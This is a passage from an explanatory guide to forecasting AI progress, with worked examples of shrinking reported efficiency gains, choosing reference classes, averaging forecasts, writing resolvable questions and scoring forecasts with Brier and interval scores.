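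None of the eight options was an S-curve, though one could bend downwards at a single point. The most successful option, which used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, also benefited from hindsight. A forecaster in early 2024 didn't know that reasoning models were coming, so couldn't have drawn the second line.

Related data can leak into a test as well. METR groups its roughly 230 tasks into about 80 families of similar tasks. When it compares ways of fitting success rates, it holds out a whole family at a time, because a curve fitted to one task would score unfairly well on its near-copies. One slope for all AI systems predicted held-out results best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that the single slope beats METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures, then improved on it with their more flexible curve.

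Passing such a test shows only that a curve predicts further values of the same measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam accepts that many benchmark forecasts were accurate but objects to using them to predict work inside AI companies.

### Discounting a reported gain

Shrinkage moves a reported effect towards the average of comparable effects, by more when the report is noisier. Smith and Winkler recommend it as the remedy for the optimizer's curse. The formula is

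estimate = m + w(x − m)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

- x is the reported gain.
- m is the average true gain of comparable methods.
- The prior variance measures how much true gains differ between those methods.
- The error variance measures how far a report of this kind tends to be from the truth.

Suppose a paper reports that a training method raises efficiency by 40%. Retests of similar methods, like those of optimizers and Transformer changes, lead a forecaster to choose m = 5%. True gains have a standard deviation of 10 points around that average, and the paper's result has an error of 15 points. Then

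w = 10² / (10² + 15²) = 100/325 ≈ 0.31

estimate = 5 + 0.31 × (40 − 5) ≈ 16%

The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 8.3 points, so the 90% range is about 2% to 29%. If the error were only 5 points, the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate 33%; if it were 30 points, the weight would be 0.1 and the estimate 8.5%. With the original error, a report of −20% would become an estimate of about −3%, because shrinkage also discounts reports of harm.

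The formula works only if errors are as likely to be too low as too high. If the inventors compared their method with a badly tuned rival, all their measurements are too high, and repeating them won't help. The forecaster has to subtract the likely bias first or wait for a fair retest. After a retest, the large discount no longer applies. If a second team finds a gain of 20% with an error of 5 points, the same formula, now starting from 16%, gives about 19%.

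A more serious problem is that the formula can hide a breakthrough. It assumes true gains follow a bell curve centered on 5%, which makes a 60% gain almost impossible. Suppose instead that one method in 20 is a breakthrough, and that breakthroughs gain 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Reported gain | Estimate from the simple formula | Estimate allowing for breakthroughs |
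|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 21% |
| 80% | 28% | 69% |

The possibility of a breakthrough hardly changes the estimate for a moderate claim, but it is the most important factor for an extreme one, because a gain of 80% is very hard to explain as an ordinary method plus noise. Someone who applied the simple formula to the first reasoning models would have discounted a real change. The one-in-20 rate is a guess, though, and a forecaster who raises it for every exciting paper is no longer discounting the claims.

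### Comparable cases and other people's estimates

The value of m depends on which past cases the forecaster counts as comparable. A reference class should contain cases that measure the same thing at a similar stage, including failures that attracted no attention. The forecaster should write down the inclusion rule before looking at the results, because otherwise it is easy to keep only the cases that support the expected answer. For a new optimizer, independent retests of earlier optimizers make a better reference class than published claims about those optimizers.

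Reference classes from before 2022 misled many people about AI because the methods changed. Erdil gives several examples. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in 20 years. At the pace they reported, reaching it would take another century or more. In their 2013 study of jobs at risk from computers, Frey and Osborne assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency. Later economists described AI as "prediction machines" because the successful systems of the 2010s learned from labelled examples. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do that included neither programming nor mathematics.

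These reference classes described systems built for one task at a time, often on small budgets. They couldn't show what would happen when developers spent far more on general models. Old classes can also make forecasts too optimistic, as when people extrapolated the 2012–2018 growth in training compute.

Even with recent data, a forecaster can face a choice between reference classes. In January 2026, Cotra had two trends to consider for the 50% time horizon. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent models had improved faster, and doubling Claude Opus 4.5's horizon every four months would have given more than 45 hours. Cotra couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so she settled on a median of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. Reporting both extrapolations would have shown readers how much the forecast depended on the choice of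 trend.

Sometimes no past case fits. For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil starts from the compute that developers might need to discover an algorithm as good as the human brain's. He puts the requirement between about 10³⁰ operations, near the top of his range for what developers had already used, and 10⁴⁵, a rough upper limit on the computation in evolution. If each tenfold step is equally likely to contain the requirement and cumulative compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers cover 3 of the 15 steps, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves that to 10% to allow for errors in the model. The result depends heavily on the upper limit, since lowering it to 10³⁶ would raise the chance before halving to 50%.

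#### When averaging helps

Averaging several forecasts usually reduces error, and the amount follows from a simple identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three people forecast test scores of 30%, 50% and 90%, and the result is 60%. Their forecasts miss by 30, 10 and 30 points, but the average forecast, 57%, misses by only 3. Its squared error is 98% lower than the mean squared error of the three forecasts, because two were too low and one was too high, so their errors mostly cancel.

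Now suppose the forecasts are 25%, 32% and 40%, and the result is 94%. The average misses by 62 points, and averaging removes only 1% of the squared error. The forecasters had all made the same mistake, so their agreement made the average look more reliable than it was.

Tournaments give good evidence for averaging. The Good Judgment Project, a group of academics and volunteers, won a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. The project gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the combined probability further from 50%, reasoning that each person had only part of the evidence. Metaculus's pooled forecast of AI benchmark results for June 2023 was slightly better than Steinhardt's.

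Shared errors limit these gains in AI forecasting. Respondents to the AI Digest survey all saw the same outdated starting figure for revenue. Some also forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates is the highest average possible under the limits listed in the survey. Averaging can dilute such an answer, but checking it against the limits would remove it. It also helps if people write down their estimates before they talk to each other or see a group forecast.

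### Writing a question and keeping score

A forecast needs a question that people who disagree would still resolve the same way. "Will AI agents manage long tasks by 2027?" fails because the forecaster can decide later what counts as long. Even a question with a numeric threshold may be ambiguous, such as whether an AI system's time horizon has passed 10 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, the answer would be yes at 11 hours 59 minutes, but no if METR excluded public tasks, which lowers the time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

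The measure can also change. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced a set of 170 tasks with 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent horizons by as much as a quarter, and in November it changed the tasks again. A good forecasting question therefore specifies the version, source, deadline and success rate, and what happens if the source disappears.

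A forecasting question can become unanswerable if the category it depends on is removed. Respondents to the AI Digest survey estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk rating in each of four areas during 2025. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings rose. Respondents gave 40% for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category in April, so that question had no answer.

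The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. For the three resolved questions it is

(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 ≈ 0.258

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, very slightly better than the median forecasts. If the persuasion question had resolved as no, the score over four questions would have been 0.233, and if it had resolved as yes, 0.283. Four questions are too few to establish much, since the cancelled question alone could have changed whether the respondents beat 0.25. OpenAI also assigned the ratings itself, so the respondents were partly forecasting the company's decisions.

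The Brier score gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If someone believes that an event has probability q but states p, their expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the score is lowest when p = q. A rule that only counted forecasts on the correct side of 50% would treat 51% and 99% as equally good.

For ranges, the simplest measure is coverage, the share that contain the outcome. If six of ten 80% ranges contain it, coverage is 60%. That looks overconfident, but a calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about 12% of the time. Coverage is also easy to game, since a range from 0% to 100% never misses a test score. The interval score prevents this by adding a penalty for misses to the width of the range. For a 90% range,

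interval score = width + 20 × distance by which the outcome falls outside

In the software firm example, the system fixed 32% of the bugs. Lower scores are better here too.

| 90% range | Width | Penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% to 29% | 6 | 60 | 66 |
| 23% to 38% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 25% to 55% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

#### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

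A score comes too late to help with the current forecast, so forecasters should also write down which events would make them revise it. Sarma and colleagues suggest two for people who expect advanced AI to take decades: AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. They add that few AI forecasts have resolved, which limits how well calibration can be checked. This is a good reason to include questions that close within a year.

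Cotra revised her forecast less than two months after making it. Claude Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She didn't take its 12-hour horizon literally, but those results made her original median of 24 hours implausible, and she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The horizon reported in November was a working week, far above 24 hours but well short of 100, so she was right to raise her forecast but may have raised it too far.

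### One claim taken through every step

Suppose a paper reports that a new method doubles training efficiency, so developers need half as much compute for the same loss. At face value, the method brings forward the date of any given level of effective compute by

months saved = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

In the corrected Bio Anchors figures, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, a twofold gain saves about 3.5 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 10.7).

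The forecaster first checks whether the gain holds as models grow. The inventors measured a twofold gain at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, the only sizes tested, so the gain appears constant over that range. But the largest models may be a hundred times bigger, and nobody outside the team has repeated the work.

Next comes the discount. Gains in efficiency multiply, so the forecaster uses logarithms. In the retest of optimizers by Wen and colleagues, the best alternatives were about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, which gives m = ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095. The forecaster judges that true gains have a standard deviation of 0.20 around this and that the report has an error of 0.32, mainly because of the untested size and a possibly weak baseline. Then

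w = 0.20² / (0.20² + 0.32²) ≈ 0.28

estimate = 0.095 + 0.28 × (0.693 − 0.095) ≈ 0.26

This means a gain of about 1.3 times and a saving of about 1.3 months. The 90% range for the true gain is 0.98 to 1.7 times, which means a saving of between roughly zero and 2.7 months. Two colleagues, working separately, estimate gains of 1.1 and 1.6 times. The geometric mean of all three estimates, which suits quantities that multiply, is still about 1.3.

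The growth rate is uncertain too. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.9. If the logarithm of effective compute grew 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would grow about 90-fold a year. The table compares that case with the central rate and the 3.6-fold growth in the original Bio Anchors forecast.

| Gain from the method | 3.6-fold growth | 10.7-fold growth | 90-fold growth |
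|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (discounted) | 2.5 months | 1.3 months | 0.7 months |
| 1.7 times (top of the range) | 5.0 months | 2.7 months | 1.4 months |
| 2 times (as reported) | 6.5 months | 3.5 months | 1.8 months |

The same method saves less time when everything else improves faster. A forecaster may also count the method twice, because the 10.7-fold rate already includes a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, which comes from methods like this one. A 1.3-fold gain is about a quarter of a normal year's algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. The forecaster should therefore bring the date forward only if the method adds to the usual improvements.

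The forecaster then writes a question. Will the old method need at least 1.5 times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss in the first independent comparison published by 31 December 2027? To count, a comparison must use models of at least 1 billion parameters and tune settings separately for each method. If nobody publishes such a comparison by then, the question is void.

If the retest's own error is 0.1 on the logarithmic scale, the 90% range for its published ratio is 0.94 to 1.8, slightly wider than the range for the true gain. The chance that the published ratio is 1.5 or more is about 23%. A forecast of 23% would get a Brier score of 0.05 if the ratio is below 1.5 and 0.59 if it is 1.5 or more. Someone who believed the original paper and forecast 90% would get 0.81 if the ratio is below 1.5 and 0.01 if it is 1.5 or more.

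Before the retest appears, the forecaster can also work out how each result would change the estimates. A ratio of 1.8 would raise the estimated gain to about 1.65 times and the saving to two and a half months, while a ratio of 1.0 would lower them to 1.07 times and about ten days.
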